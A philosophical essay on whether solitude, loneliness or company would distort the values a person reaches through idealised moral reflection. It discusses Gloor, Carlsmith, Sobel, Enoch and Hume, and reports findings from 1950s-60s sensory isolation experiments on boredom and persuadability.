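# How solitude and company can distort idealised moral reflection

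## What an idealised reflection procedure is

In moral philosophy, an idealised reflection procedure is an imagined process of thinking under far better conditions than anyone has in real life. Some philosophers hold that people should value whatever they would value at the end of it. The conditions usually include ample time, full information and freedom from plain errors of reasoning. They must also specify whether the person thinks alone or with others. Years of thinking alone may make a person lonely or bored, while someone who thinks among friends may drift towards their values or take up views that make a good impression. Either setting could change the values the person ends up with and therefore, on this view, what the person should value.

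### Why anyone would define values this way

Most people can name something they once cared about and now think they were wrong to care about. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, can easily explain this as a mistake about those facts. Anti-realists, who deny that there are such facts, need another explanation. If only a person's own attitudes make a value right for that person, a change in those attitudes seems more like a change in taste than the correction of a mistake.

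Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last in a series of essays defending anti-realism, argues that anti-realists can be right or wrong about their idealised values, meaning what they would value if "perfectly wise and informed". People can be mistaken about this, just as they can about how they would behave in a fire. Gloor adds that the approach also suits people who are unsure about realism. If there are objective moral truths, a perfectly wise and informed person can hope to find them, if anyone can.

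Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines idealising subjectivism as the view that something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, and because, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after going through some idealisation procedure. Evaluative attitudes include judgements, desires, commitments and plans. A realist could accept this definition without the words "and because", since a fully informed person would presumably notice what is objectively valuable and value it. The idealising subjectivist holds instead that the thing is valuable for the person because they would value it under those conditions.

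Carlsmith's examples show the range of mistakes he wants the view to cover. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. Denny leans towards buying a grand piano with money that would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but he would choose otherwise if he pictured those lives more vividly. Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers, and she would reject the passion if she knew this. Company had shaped Betty's values before any idealisation began.

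Alfred's error is easy to correct, because we can tell him about the robot without changing his wishes. The other cases are harder, and Carlsmith explains why by imagining a machine with a single goal, to maximise paperclips, written into its code. Its programmers could make it cleverer and better informed, then read the code to check that the goal had survived. A person's values can't be read in this way, because beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together. The idealisation procedure has to turn this tangle into something definite. On this view, the result is the person's real values, so nobody can check it against them. Seemingly minor decisions about the procedure, such as who is in the room, may therefore matter a great deal.

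### Ideal advisers

Idealising subjectivism is related to older theories, most of them about what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which the better of two options is the one that a person fully acquainted with both would prefer for its own sake, moral considerations aside. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and many others developed the idea into what are now called full-information or ideal-adviser theories. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, says roughly that these theories share the idea that to ask what is good for me is to ask what my fully informed self would want me to pursue.

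Peter Railton's version is among the best known. In "Moral Realism" (1986; reprinted in Railton 2003, *Facts, Values, and Norms*), he imagines an ordinary person, A, and A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ considers what he would want himself to want if he had to step back into A's shoes. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie whatever he craves. Railton does not adopt Carlsmith's "because". On his account, facts about Lonnie's constitution and situation make it true that clear fluids are good for him, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts.

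In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt described something closer to a process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it does not require a therapist. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment, and the desire counts as rational if it survives. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* reports that Brandt ruled out several other ways of changing the desire, among them rewards and punishments, evaluative language, artificially induced relaxation and the "prestige of someone". He feared that any of these could covertly introduce values. The person may therefore learn facts from others, but must not adopt a view because an impressive person holds it.

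David Enoch questions why we should idealise at all if there is no independent truth for the ideal person to find. People improve a watch, he points out, because the time does not depend on the watch. Sobel replies that idealising is worthwhile because it gives a person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. Testers who want to know someone's favourite ice cream, for example, can have her cleanse her palate between flavours without any idea which flavour should win. This is a good reply, at least for ice cream, but a tasting takes only minutes, so the taster doesn't become lonely as someone might during a long period of reflection.

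Railton's A+ doesn't get lonely either, because he receives his knowledge and powers all at once. Railton doesn't need to say where A+ acquired them, how long it took or who was with him. Those questions arise once we imagine the reflection as a period of someone's life.

### A retreat by a lake

Gloor divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The reflection environment is the setting, with all the options it offers. The reflection strategy is how the reflector, the person whose values are in question, would use those options. A reflector might use the same environment in very different ways, and the same habits of mind might lead to different conclusions in another environment.

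Gloor's main example, which he calls his favourite thinking environment, is a comfortable place for intellectual work, such as a technology company's campus or a mansion beside a forest lake. The outside world is paused. The reflector has a well-meaning, superintelligent AI adviser fluent in many schools of philosophy. Its designers have made it as neutral about values as they can, although Gloor concedes that no one can do philosophy without some commitments about how to do it. The adviser answers questions and helps set up experiments in virtual reality. The reflector can hold simulated conversations with historical figures or living philosophers, and can study what conclusions other people reached through reflection and how their circumstances affected it. She can copy her younger self and see what the copy comes to value after reading the same authors in a different order. She can try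 out new emotions, or live a simulated life as someone of another sex, ethnicity or class, to test herself for bias.

The copies can write up what they have learnt, and if the reflector trusts the experiment, she can give one of them the authority to decide. At the end, whoever holds that authority gives the adviser a precise specification of values, such as a mathematical utility function, and those values are the reflector's idealised values.

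Other environments leave her less freedom. Gloor describes one in which the AI adviser composes a tree of yes-or-no questions, and each set of answers corresponds to a type of values, as in a personality quiz. He would not want to go through it himself, though he grants that a designer could make it reliably avoid fanatical results. Another procedure, HCH, which an AI safety researcher proposed as a way to formalise idealised judgement, consists of people in boxes who break questions into smaller questions and answer them. In the lakeside retreat, which is at the permissive end, the reflector decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop.

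Gloor places the strategies a person might follow in the retreat on a spectrum from conservative to open-minded. With a conservative strategy, she guards opinions she already holds, and Gloor calls opinions guarded in this way convictions. At the extreme, she has made up her mind and has nothing to gain from the retreat. With an open-minded strategy, she tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, and holds off forming convictions. Since she has to hand over a specification eventually, even an open-minded strategy must turn conservative towards the end. If moral realism were true, the right time to commit would obviously be when she knew enough to see the correct answer. Gloor thinks realism is probably false and that no moment is right for everyone. He argues that designing a retreat already takes many judgement calls, and that a person fit to make those beforehand may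 be fit to form some moral convictions beforehand too. People also have more practice with ordinary moral questions than with planning a sequence of virtual lives. He advises nearly everybody against either extreme.

A reflector's strategy also affects how far other people can sway her. If she arrives with firm convictions about the treatment of animals and guards them, she will probably keep them even if she spends every evening with people who disagree. Someone who has deliberately put off forming any convictions is less equipped to resist that influence. Gloor thinks a person has good reason to form some convictions early if she doubts her ability to withstand unwanted drift in her views once the reflection has begun.

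### Alone or in company

One of the judgement calls is who else should live in the mansion, which Gloor covers in two sentences in a list. Years alone could make the reflector lonely and bored, which may have undesired effects on the outcome. She could add other people, but her choice of people is likely to influence her as well. Gloor names two ways this could happen, social signalling and the extra sympathy she may feel for the values of people she loves. Social signalling covers anything a person says, does or believes that is shaped by what it will show others about her, whether or not she intends this.

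He does not say what loneliness would do to somebody's values, or how strong any of these influences might be. He heads the entry "Social distortions", but people disagree about whether a wife's sympathy for her husband's values distorts her reflection or belongs in it. The difficulty is still real, because the reflector has no neutral option. She must reflect either alone or with some people and not others. If equally good choices of company would lead her to different values, her values are under-defined, meaning that no fact about her settles which of them are hers.

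Several features of the retreat make the difficulty worse. Gloor expects the reflection could take an unusually long time. The reflector cannot call or visit anyone she knows, because the pause has stopped them all. She also decides when to finish, so if she is miserable, she has a motive to finish early. Gloor lists a similar pitfall of such procedures, in which people lock in some set of values on impulse to be done with it, but he attributes this to the strangeness of the surroundings and does not mention loneliness.

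Carlsmith describes a thought experiment that has a solitary version and a crowded one. In the first, he imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how things would turn out if he acted differently. The ghost is alone and not much cleverer than he is. He says he trusts it more because its modest powers make it easier to imagine and more recognisably him. In the second version, the ghost can copy itself, bring in any actual or possible people and build a whole civilisation, which eventually reports back on what it values. Carlsmith begins to wonder whether different versions of the civilisation would diverge from very similar starting points, and as the ghosts become stranger to him, he starts to lose confidence in their values.

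The solitary ghost has unlimited patience, so it never gets bored. We could likewise suppose that Gloor's reflector never tires of her own company. But someone who doesn't mind spending a century alone is rather unusual, and she may care less than the original person did about friendship, family or belonging. Stipulating the loneliness away therefore seems only to move the problem from her surroundings to her character. Gloor raises the general worry elsewhere in his list, when he asks whether a reflector who has altered her own mind should still trust the judgement of the person she has become.

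### Isolation, loneliness, boredom and solitude

Being alone can mean isolation, loneliness or boredom, which would not all affect a reflector in the same way. Isolation is the absence of other people, which an observer could verify. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company. A lighthouse keeper may be isolated but content, while a student may feel lonely at a crowded party. Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting something to occupy one's mind and finding nothing that does. It does not require a lack of company, and someone who spent forty years with the same six companions could be very bored.

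Chosen solitude is isolation that a person wants, often so that she can work or think without interruption, and that she is free to end. The lakeside retreat starts as chosen solitude if the reflector decides to go there by herself. After some years, though, she might long for company and stay only because she thinks she ought to finish. She would then be lonely as well as isolated, and her solitude would no longer be chosen in this sense.

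Isolation, loneliness and boredom also have different remedies. Bringing people into the mansion ends her isolation by definition, but it relieves her loneliness only if they provide the kind of company she lacks. If she misses her sister, living with a panel of moral philosophers might not help. The virtual-reality experiments could prevent boredom for a very long time without easing her loneliness. Whether the AI adviser and the simulated philosophers count as company depends on what they are and on what she believes about them. The suffering of prisoners in solitary confinement is an uncertain guide to how a volunteer who can stop whenever she likes would fare, because prisoners did not choose their isolation and cannot end it.

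## When an influence on reflection counts as a distortion

Suppose a reflector spends twenty years alone in the lakeside mansion and comes out convinced that friendship matters most. If she had spent those years among friends, she would have taken friendship for granted and put knowledge first. Many people would say that loneliness distorted her values, which implies that her values are wrong about something. But if reflection is what makes certain values hers, as idealising subjectivists hold, it is unclear what those values could be wrong about.

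### The watch that cannot be wrong

The difficulty can be set out as a short argument:

1. An influence distorts a process only if it makes the process miss a right answer.
2. Idealised reflection makes its own answer right, so there is no independent answer for it to miss.
3. Therefore nothing can distort idealised reflection.

The first premise is close to what "distort" means, and the second seems to follow from idealising subjectivism. Yet hardly anyone could accept the conclusion. Carlsmith observes that enough blows to the head, brainwashing and rewiring could make you want to eat bricks. No idealiser wants to say that this process would reveal what you value.

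The argument adapts one from David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), the source of the comparison with a watch. If the time depended on the watch, Enoch writes in a passage that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". A flat battery could then never make the watch wrong. Similarly, if the reflector's values depend on her reflection, loneliness may be unable to make that reflection wrong.

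Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to count people's actual desires, but that doing so gives hopeless results, as when Alfred wants his robot puppy to be happy. Idealised desires give better results, but Enoch thinks that only someone who believes in independent values has a good reason to idealise. He doesn't accept the better results as a reason, because many different theories could deliver them. He also doesn't accept as a reason that we ordinarily trust our judgement more when we are well informed. In his view, we do so because we tacitly believe in independent values that clear thinking helps us see. He leaves subjectivists one way to defend idealising, which is to admit that this belief is false and propose a revised practice that keeps what is useful in the old one. Sobel remarks that many prominent idealisers have offered their theories in that spirit.

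Sobel's reply in effect limits the second premise. Even if there are no independent facts about what is valuable, there are independent facts about what each option would be like. Someone who wants an option only because she has a false picture of it wants what she imagines, and in that sense doesn't really want the option itself. Sobel also doubts that idealisers are rigging their theories to reach answers they already favour. It is hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so anyone trying to rig the result would have chosen a more predictable procedure.

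Sobel's reply helps with some effects of solitude. If the reflector has forgotten how tiresome friends can be, her picture of friendship is false, and Sobel can explain the error. But she may remember this and still long for them, and then his reply gives no reason to discount her longing. Her picture also can't be fully complete. Sobel argued in an earlier paper that nobody could learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like, since after one kiss none of the others would be a first. Similarly, unless she makes copies of herself, a reflector can't meet each of two teachers before the other has influenced her.

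In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that Sobel had not answered the challenge. Dale Dorsey argues, in an abstract for a talk, that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. At least two roles matter here. Idealisation can correct the reflector's picture of her options, and Sobel gives a good reason for this. It can also determine which influences may shape her once that picture is accurate, but this needs a separate reason.

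### What a moral realist can say

A moral realist can give a much simpler account, in which a distortion is an influence that leads the reflector away from the moral truth. The realist accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Twenty years of loneliness misled the reflector if friendship isn't the greatest good, but if it is, they may have helped her see something that people with friends overlook.

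An influence can also lead to the truth by luck. Carlsmith's Betty, who wants to impress her friend, may still have picked an excellent cause. So a careful realist will ask whether wanting to impress friends generally produces true moral beliefs, and will distrust the influence if it doesn't.

The realist still has to identify misleading influences before knowing the truth. One possible method Carlsmith discusses is to use the standards of reasoning that have proved accurate where we can check the answers, as in mathematics and physics. He asks why this method should appeal to someone who thinks there is no independent truth about value. Simple theories may do well in physics because the physical world is simple, but that is no reason to have simple values. A realist can at least hope moral truth resembles other kinds of truth.

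Realists and anti-realists will also react differently when company changes the result of reflection. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor says that if realism is true, other people's failure to share a moral conviction is evidence of a mistake, whereas if anti-realism is true, it need not weaken the conviction. Two reflectors who differ only in their housemates might arrive at opposite views about the treatment of animals. If there is a single moral truth about animals, at least one of them is mistaken. If there isn't, their disagreement shows only that company affected their views. To call that effect a distortion, an anti-realist needs a criterion that doesn't mention moral truth, and there are four obvious candidates.

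### Influences that work whatever their content

Carlsmith considers the idea that a process of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. He imagines Bob, a fiery orator who can convince people of anything. If Bob moved into the mansion and persuaded the reflector to become an egoist, we could object that she would have become an altruist if he had argued for altruism. The same objection applies if she absorbs whatever her housemates believe. The idea would also explain why Brandt excluded other people's prestige from cognitive psychotherapy, since a prestigious person can make almost any opinion look better.

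Love for one's family is a problem for this criterion. As Carlsmith remarks, attachment to a family or home town is partly independent of content, because someone with a different upbringing would have become attached to a different family or town. Yet few people would conclude that a daughter's love for her father is a distortion.

The criterion also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A different novel wouldn't have this effect, so the criterion gives no reason to object to this one. Yet an altruist who learns that the book would convert her might well regard it as a kind of brainwashing. Gloor describes a sweet, inspired by the Narnia stories, so delicious that many people who taste it would give up all their other values to eat more. They might feel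 convinced of a morality centred on sweets, but an onlooker would think something had gone wrong.

It is also unclear why an anti-realist should care whether an influence would have worked whatever view it promoted. The usual reason is that a method that can persuade people of anything is a poor guide to the truth, but the anti-realist can't appeal to that here. The reflector might hate the idea that her values depend on who happened to speak to her. That would be a good reason to discount Bob's influence, but it depends on her own attitudes, which the next two criteria use directly.

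### Learning where a value came from

Betty would drop her cause if she learnt that she cared about it because she wanted to impress Beatrice, so we can call that wish a distortion without claiming to know which causes are worth caring about. A criterion based on the person's reaction also sensibly doesn't count a daughter's love for her father as distorted, since she can accept that she would have loved another father and go on loving the one she has.

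Now suppose that Clara took up the same cause for the same reason. She has worked for it for ten years, and when she learns how her interest began, she laughs and carries on. If she has found good reasons of her own in the meantime, the criterion seems right not to count her passion as distorted. But perhaps she laughs because ten years among fellow activists have left her unable to question the cause. Her approval would then come from the same company whose influence we wanted to assess.

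In Carlsmith's more extreme version, anyone who could brainwash you into maximising paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". He calls a procedure self-ratifying if a person who had gone through it would choose it, and he thinks this standard is much too easy to meet. The novel that converts people to egoism is self-ratifying, since its readers come to think that it opened their eyes. So is a machine that gives people such intense bliss that they come to regard time inside it as the highest good. The reflector would presumably approve of a good procedure too, so we can't tell from her approval afterwards which kind she went through.

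Betty's disapproval may be no more reliable. She might drop the cause because she is embarrassed to look like a follower, in which case she would still be trying to make a good impression. A very scrupulous reflector might reject every value she could trace to her upbringing or evolution, which could leave her with none.

### Permission from the starting self

Later approval is a poor test because the influence has already affected the person who gives it. We could instead ask the reflector, before she begins, which influences she would accept. If she objects to brainwashing beforehand, it counts as a distortion even if she would be grateful afterwards. This criterion also deals well with what Gloor calls addiction traps. For example, a reflector might ask the AI adviser for an experiment about different types of pleasure, then spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget many of her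 ideals. She would have agreed to an experiment, but presumably not to these results.

Connie Rosati defends a related view, two-tier internalism. As Sobel describes it, the desires that matter are those we would have under conditions we find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. Sobel would resist the view, but he thinks it better ensures that a person's good isn't alien to her than a view that counts all and only her actual desires.

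But the starting self may be ignorant or prejudiced. Imagine a man who despises immigrants and would never agree to live with one, because he suspects it might soften him. He ends up sharing the mansion with an immigrant anyway, and after a few years they are close friends and he has lost his contempt. The criterion classes the friendship as a distortion because his starting self would have forbidden it, though most of us would say it corrected him.

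Carlsmith has the same worry about letting people's present attitudes determine the procedure. Some people would choose a procedure that locked in their beliefs so early that they never became well informed. If their preference determines which procedure is right for them, nothing can show that the preference was a mistake. Others are torn about how they want to reflect, just as they are about what to value.

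To fix this, we could ask what the starting self would permit if she were wiser, but then we must say what makes her wiser. Carlsmith compares this approach to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to use the best procedure to vote on one. He also sees no natural place to stop adding checks. Even if ten copies of him spent a thousand years examining each step of his reasoning, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies, or a billion years.

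It helps to ask the starting self to approve kinds of influence rather than particular results. If she could veto every conclusion she disliked, reflection could never change her mind about anything important. But the two can't be fully separated. Carlsmith points out that a person may reasonably begin to doubt a procedure she has endorsed when she learns it would make her give up something she cherishes. The altruist in his example knows exactly what the novel would do to her and still has to decide whether to read it.

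### Hunger, loneliness and other passing states

Sobel's ice-cream test includes precautions against temporary states. The taster should be comparably hungry for each flavour, and the order should vary in case she starts with the taste of toothpaste in her mouth. Someone reflecting on her values could take similar precautions. If she specifies them on a miserable evening and would have chosen differently after a night's sleep, it is reasonable to count her state that evening as a distortion. Carlsmith's Ernesto, trapped under a boulder, will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really doesn't want to, but he would want himself to do it if he could step back and think dispassionately, so it seems right to discount his reluctance.

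Denny is a harder case, since a vivid picture of the lives at stake would turn him from the grand piano to the malaria charity, but the vividness would probably fade by the next morning, as fear and hunger do. If we discount every passing state, we lose the sympathy that was supposed to correct him. We could say that sympathy makes Denny aware of something real about those lives, while terror merely stops Ernesto from thinking clearly, but then we would be judging the two states by their accuracy, not by whether they pass. Calm is also a passing state, and Carlsmith asks why we should prefer "a cool hour, instead of a hot one".

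Gloor cites Nate Soares on the desperation that can lead people to devote their lives to the world's problems. The lakeside retreat removes this feeling almost completely, because the outside world is on pause and there is no one to rescue and no hurry. Gloor expects that reflection there might feel less like a mission and more like writing the novel one had always wanted to write. One could say that desperation distorts people's values and the retreat frees them from it, or that the absence of desperation is the distortion. Gloor leaves open whether the change is good or bad.

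Keeping a state constant doesn't necessarily remove its influence. A ravenous taster may prefer the richest ice cream even if she is equally hungry each time she tries a flavour. Likewise, a reflector who feels equally lonely whenever she considers a possible life will tend to favour the lives with more people in them. To correct for this, we would have to decide how lonely a person should be when she chooses her values, which Sobel's precaution doesn't specify. After twenty years, her loneliness may also no longer be a passing state.

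### Judgement calls and pitfalls

Each criterion covers some influences that seem clearly objectionable, but none classifies every case correctly. Gloor instead divides the problems of reflection into pitfalls and judgement calls. Pitfalls are failures that a reflector could avoid in theory, though perhaps not easily in practice. They include addiction traps, unfairly persuasive arguments and attacks by people who simulate someone's reflection in order to influence its outcome. Judgement calls are choices the reflector has to make about how to set up the reflection. Gloor's list of these begins with "social distortions" and includes the order in which she learns things and whether to enhance her own mind.

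Social distortions belong there because the reflector can't avoid them. She can do without a pleasure machine, but she has to reflect either alone or in company. "Distortion" is a slightly odd word for this, because it suggests that some other arrangement would have left her values undistorted.

It is also hard to see how she could choose her companions neutrally. Arthur Ripstein, as quoted by Sobel, argues that we can't choose between ways of idealising a person without looking at the results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel replies that the aim of giving someone an accurate picture can guide the choice. That aim would give her a good reason to prefer honest housemates to liars, but it wouldn't help her choose between two honest groups who understand the options equally well and care about different things. If she chose the group whose values she already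 preferred, she would have settled part of the answer in advance.

A housemate can present both kinds of problem. One who lies to the reflector, or tries to exploit her weaknesses, is a pitfall, since the reflector could have lived with someone else. The influence of a sincere and likeable housemate is a judgement call, because any congenial companion would have a similar influence. Gloor draws a similar line between two kinds of persuasion. He lists framing effects among the judgement calls, since even a well-designed AI adviser has to word its advice somehow. Unfairly persuasive arguments are a pitfall, and a reflector can run into them by asking the adviser for whatever arguments persuade the most people.

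Gloor considers the objection that we should ignore avoidable pitfalls when we ask how far to rely on idealised reflection. He sees some merit in it but isn't sure, because people would probably make mistakes inside the procedure too. Whether we should ignore such pitfalls depends on what we are using the procedure for. If we only want to define someone's values, we can stipulate that nobody lies to her. If we want to know whether a real person should trust a long period of reflection, we have to consider how likely she is to be deceived. In either case, stipulation doesn't settle who should be with her while she reflects.

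### A working definition

The most useful parts of the criteria can be combined as follows:

*An influence on reflection is a distortion if it changes the values the reflector reaches, and either it has this effect only because she is mistaken about herself or her options, or it works in a way that her starting self, given an accurate account of how it works, would refuse to let shape her values.*

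Betty's wish to impress Beatrice is a distortion because it affects her only while she is unaware of it. Brainwashing is a distortion for anyone who would have refused it, even if she is grateful for it later. Love for a parent usually isn't one, because most people are happy for it to shape their values even though they know they could have had different parents. The egoist novel may be a distortion for some readers but not others, depending on whether they are willing to let novels change them in that way.

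The starting self needs an accurate account of the influence for the same reason Sobel gives for informing people about their options. If the man who despises immigrants refuses to live with one because of false beliefs about them, he is refusing something he has only imagined. If he would still refuse without those beliefs, the definition counts the friendship as a distortion of his values. A realist can avoid this unwelcome result by saying that his contempt was simply wrong, but an anti-realist who wants to say that the friendship revealed his real values has to explain what makes them his.

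Someone could still demand that the starting self be wiser as well as better informed about the influence, which would restart Carlsmith's regress. The definition stops after one round of information, and that is a judgement call. It also doesn't settle cases where the starting self is torn. For example, she may be unable to say whether she wants her husband's opinions to influence hers, even though she isn't mistaken about him or herself. The definition then doesn't determine whether his influence is a distortion.

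If the woman who spent twenty years alone has forgotten what friends are like, the definition counts her loneliness as a distortion. If she remembers them accurately, it depends on whether she would have accepted the influence of loneliness before she went. She might have been willing to learn from years of longing how much friendship matters, or she might have refused for the same reason that people avoid shopping for food when they are hungry. To decide, she would have needed to know how years of loneliness affect a person's judgement.

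## Loneliness and boredom in long solitary reflection

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes how long philosophical work has affected his state of mind. He feels a "forelorn solitude" and pictures himself as a strange monster expelled from society. He has offended the metaphysicians, logicians, mathematicians and theologians, and nobody will join him. He notices that his opinions "loosen and fall of themselves" when no one else approves of them.

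His reasoning makes things worse. Believing whatever his imagination suggests would lead him to many absurdities, but strict reasoning alone undermines itself and leaves him no grounds for any belief, in philosophy or in ordinary life. He can no longer see any opinion as more likely than another, and asks where he is, what he is and whose anger he should dread.

He can't reason his way out of this state, but an evening with friends relieves it. He dines, plays backgammon, talks and is merry, and after three or four hours his speculations look so "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he has no heart to go back to them. He feels ready to throw his books into the fire. Later, when he has tired of company and gone for a solitary walk by a river, he becomes curious again about the principles of moral good and evil, among other things.

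If someone had asked Hume for a final statement of his views, he would have given one answer at his desk and a very different one at the backgammon table, even though nobody had refuted his arguments in between. A reflector in the lakeside retreat has the same problem, and she does eventually have to give a final statement. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, lists existential breakdown among the ways that reflection could go wrong, and Hume seems to have had a mild one at his desk.

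It isn't clear that solitude caused Hume's despair, however. The despair came partly from the arguments themselves, which he says had "heated my brain". He credits his recovery to a relaxed mind or to some distraction that makes a lively impression on the senses, and backgammon could provide that even against an opponent he disliked. The retreat could easily include games, but not his friends, because the pause has stopped them along with everyone else.

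Loneliness and boredom could change a reflector's values in several ways. She might overrate company because she longs for it, become easier to persuade, adopt an extreme view because it makes her life feel meaningful, or stop reflecting early to escape the solitude. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, and the isolation experiments of the 1950s and 1960s bear mainly on persuasion and stopping early.

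### Students in goggles, soldiers in the dark

In the 1950s the psychologist Woodburn Heron paid students at McGill University in Montreal $20 a day to lie idle on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle, according to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*. They wore translucent goggles that let in only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. Time presented the experiment as a way to understand why radar operators miss blips and drivers crash on monotonous roads. Heron's colleague Donald Hebb had another reason for the work. Canada's History quotes him as saying that Russian methods, which he knew little about, seemed to produce "some peculiar changes of attitude", and that perceptual isolation was one possible cause. The Canadian Defence Research Board gave him a secret grant to investigate.

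Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported impaired thinking, childish emotional responses, hallucinations and altered brain waves. Other laboratories didn't always find the same effects. According to Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, some researchers described marked disturbances of thinking, imagery and the sense of time, while a Princeton team working under very carefully controlled conditions found virtually no after-effects.

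An unusually large project followed at an American army base in Monterey, California. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) describe showing 551 soldiers a dark, soundproof cubicle and asking each privately whether he would volunteer to be shut in it for four days. Of the 401 who agreed, they randomly chose 176 for the cubicle and another 176 as controls, who led almost normal lives on the base.

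All the isolated men found the experience unpleasant. They reported severe boredom, restlessness, anger, irrational fears and trouble telling sleep from waking. They also said they couldn't concentrate, and they did worse than the controls on demanding tasks such as solving problems by induction. But isolation had no apparent effect on simple addition, and in a dull test of listening for tones, they reacted faster and missed fewer tones than the controls.

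After three days in the dark, isolated men often described strikingly realistic visual scenes, but so did controls who had spent about an hour in a dark room. Darkness seems to have been enough to produce these scenes, so a reflector in a well-lit mansion probably needn't worry about them. Boredom and trouble concentrating are more serious possibilities, since working out what to value is demanding.

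### Longing for company

A person who longs for company may come to value it more than she otherwise would. She might overestimate how happy friends would make her, or she might picture friendship accurately and simply care about it more. Under the working definition, loneliness is a distortion if it gives her a false picture of one of her options. If it just makes her care more about friendship, it is a distortion only if her starting self would have refused its influence.

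Deprivation doesn't always produce longing, though. Myers and colleagues expected isolated men to seek out stimulation, so they gave them a lever that switched on dinner music, a plain tone or white noise, but found no reliable difference in how much the isolated men and the controls used it. When the lever instead switched off an unpleasant noise, 70% of the isolated men were still pulling it after 20 minutes, compared with 23% of the controls.

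Many of the isolated men coped by withdrawing. They lay quietly and tried to avoid contact with the outside world, even in their thoughts. Meaningful sounds excited them but also made them resentful, because the sounds reminded them of a more varied world they weren't yet free to return to.

A lonely reflector might similarly protect herself by not thinking about her friends if it hurts to do so. After some years, friendship could drop out of her deliberations almost completely, and loneliness would then have led her to value company too little. The comparison is loose, because missing a friend is different from missing dinner music, and four days is a short time. Still, if loneliness can push her values in either direction, we can't correct for it just by giving less weight to her conclusions about friendship.

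### Persuading isolated people

The McGill researchers tested whether isolation makes people easier to persuade by playing them recordings about ghosts, poltergeists and extrasensory perception. According to Myers and colleagues, each isolated student spent 18 hours in goggles and cuffs, with a fan masking other sounds, then heard nine recorded lectures and could ask to hear them again as often as he wished. Control students heard the same lectures in a bare, lighted room. The isolated students asked for more repeats than the controls, rated the subject as more interesting and important, and moved further towards belief in psychic phenomena.

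Most of these students had started out neutral and knew little about the subject. Myers and colleagues ran a similar test on soldiers' opinions of Turks to see whether isolation would also help to overturn an existing opinion. After 48 hours, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could listen to a three-minute message about Turks, which was favourable for men who disliked them and unfavourable for men who liked them. Both messages were factual but one-sided, and each man had 75 minutes to replay his as often as he wanted.

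The isolated men again asked for more repeats, but their opinions moved no further than those of the controls. Among men who had scored well on the army's intelligence measure, the isolated subgroups shifted by an average of 1.0 to 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 to 6.3 points for controls. The contrast between more and less intelligent men was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Myers and colleagues suspect that the brighter men noticed the attempt to influence them and resisted it.

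They found something similar when they tested conformity. After about 72 hours, each soldier had to match bursts of tones after hearing what he took to be the answers of three other men. The voices were recordings, and on six of the 18 problems they agreed on a wrong answer. Overall, the isolated men went along with the wrong answers no more than the controls did. Less intelligent isolated men did seem to give in more, but this is weak evidence that isolation makes anyone more compliant. The pattern came from an analysis of only the 49 men who had made mistakes in a practice test, and the results exclude 19 of the 58 men who began this isolation, because they left early.

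A subtler method had more effect. Myers and colleagues asked soldiers to memorise word pairs, supposedly as a test of recall. Half of the men heard "Greeks" paired with words such as "kind" and "beautiful", and "Armenians" with words such as "cruel" and "ugly". The other half heard the reverse. Each man then rated both groups. Among those who hadn't worked out the purpose, the isolated men favoured the group paired with positive words by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the controls. Isolated men who had worked it out appeared to resist. When the men rated the groups again after the isolation ended, the isolated men's scores had fallen slightly and the controls' had risen slightly, leaving no significant difference between them.

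Myers and colleagues conclude generally that isolation makes people more susceptible to influence. This seems too strong, because isolation didn't make the message about Turks more persuasive and had no overall effect on conformity. Their results and McGill's better support the narrower claim that isolation makes people keener to listen, and may make them easier to influence if they have no settled view or don't notice the attempt. If the word pairs worked on the isolated men only because the men didn't know what was happening to them, this influence was a distortion under the working definition.

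The narrower claim is a problem for an open-minded reflector. She has deliberately held off forming convictions, so she is in the same position as the McGill students, who had no firm opinion about ghosts. In the mansion she would still have an AI adviser and plenty to read. After a few lonely years she might listen eagerly to anything, and give the first author she picked up more attention than he deserved. Isolation would also have the separate effect of leaving her with nobody to argue back.

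### Boredom and bold ideas

Boredom might also make extreme views more attractive. Suppose a reflector has spent ten years thinking about modest claims about kindness, honesty and fairness, and has run out of new thoughts about them. A doctrine that everything in the universe ought to serve a single purpose would give her something new to think about, with enough problems to occupy her for another decade. It might also make her years of reflection seem very important.

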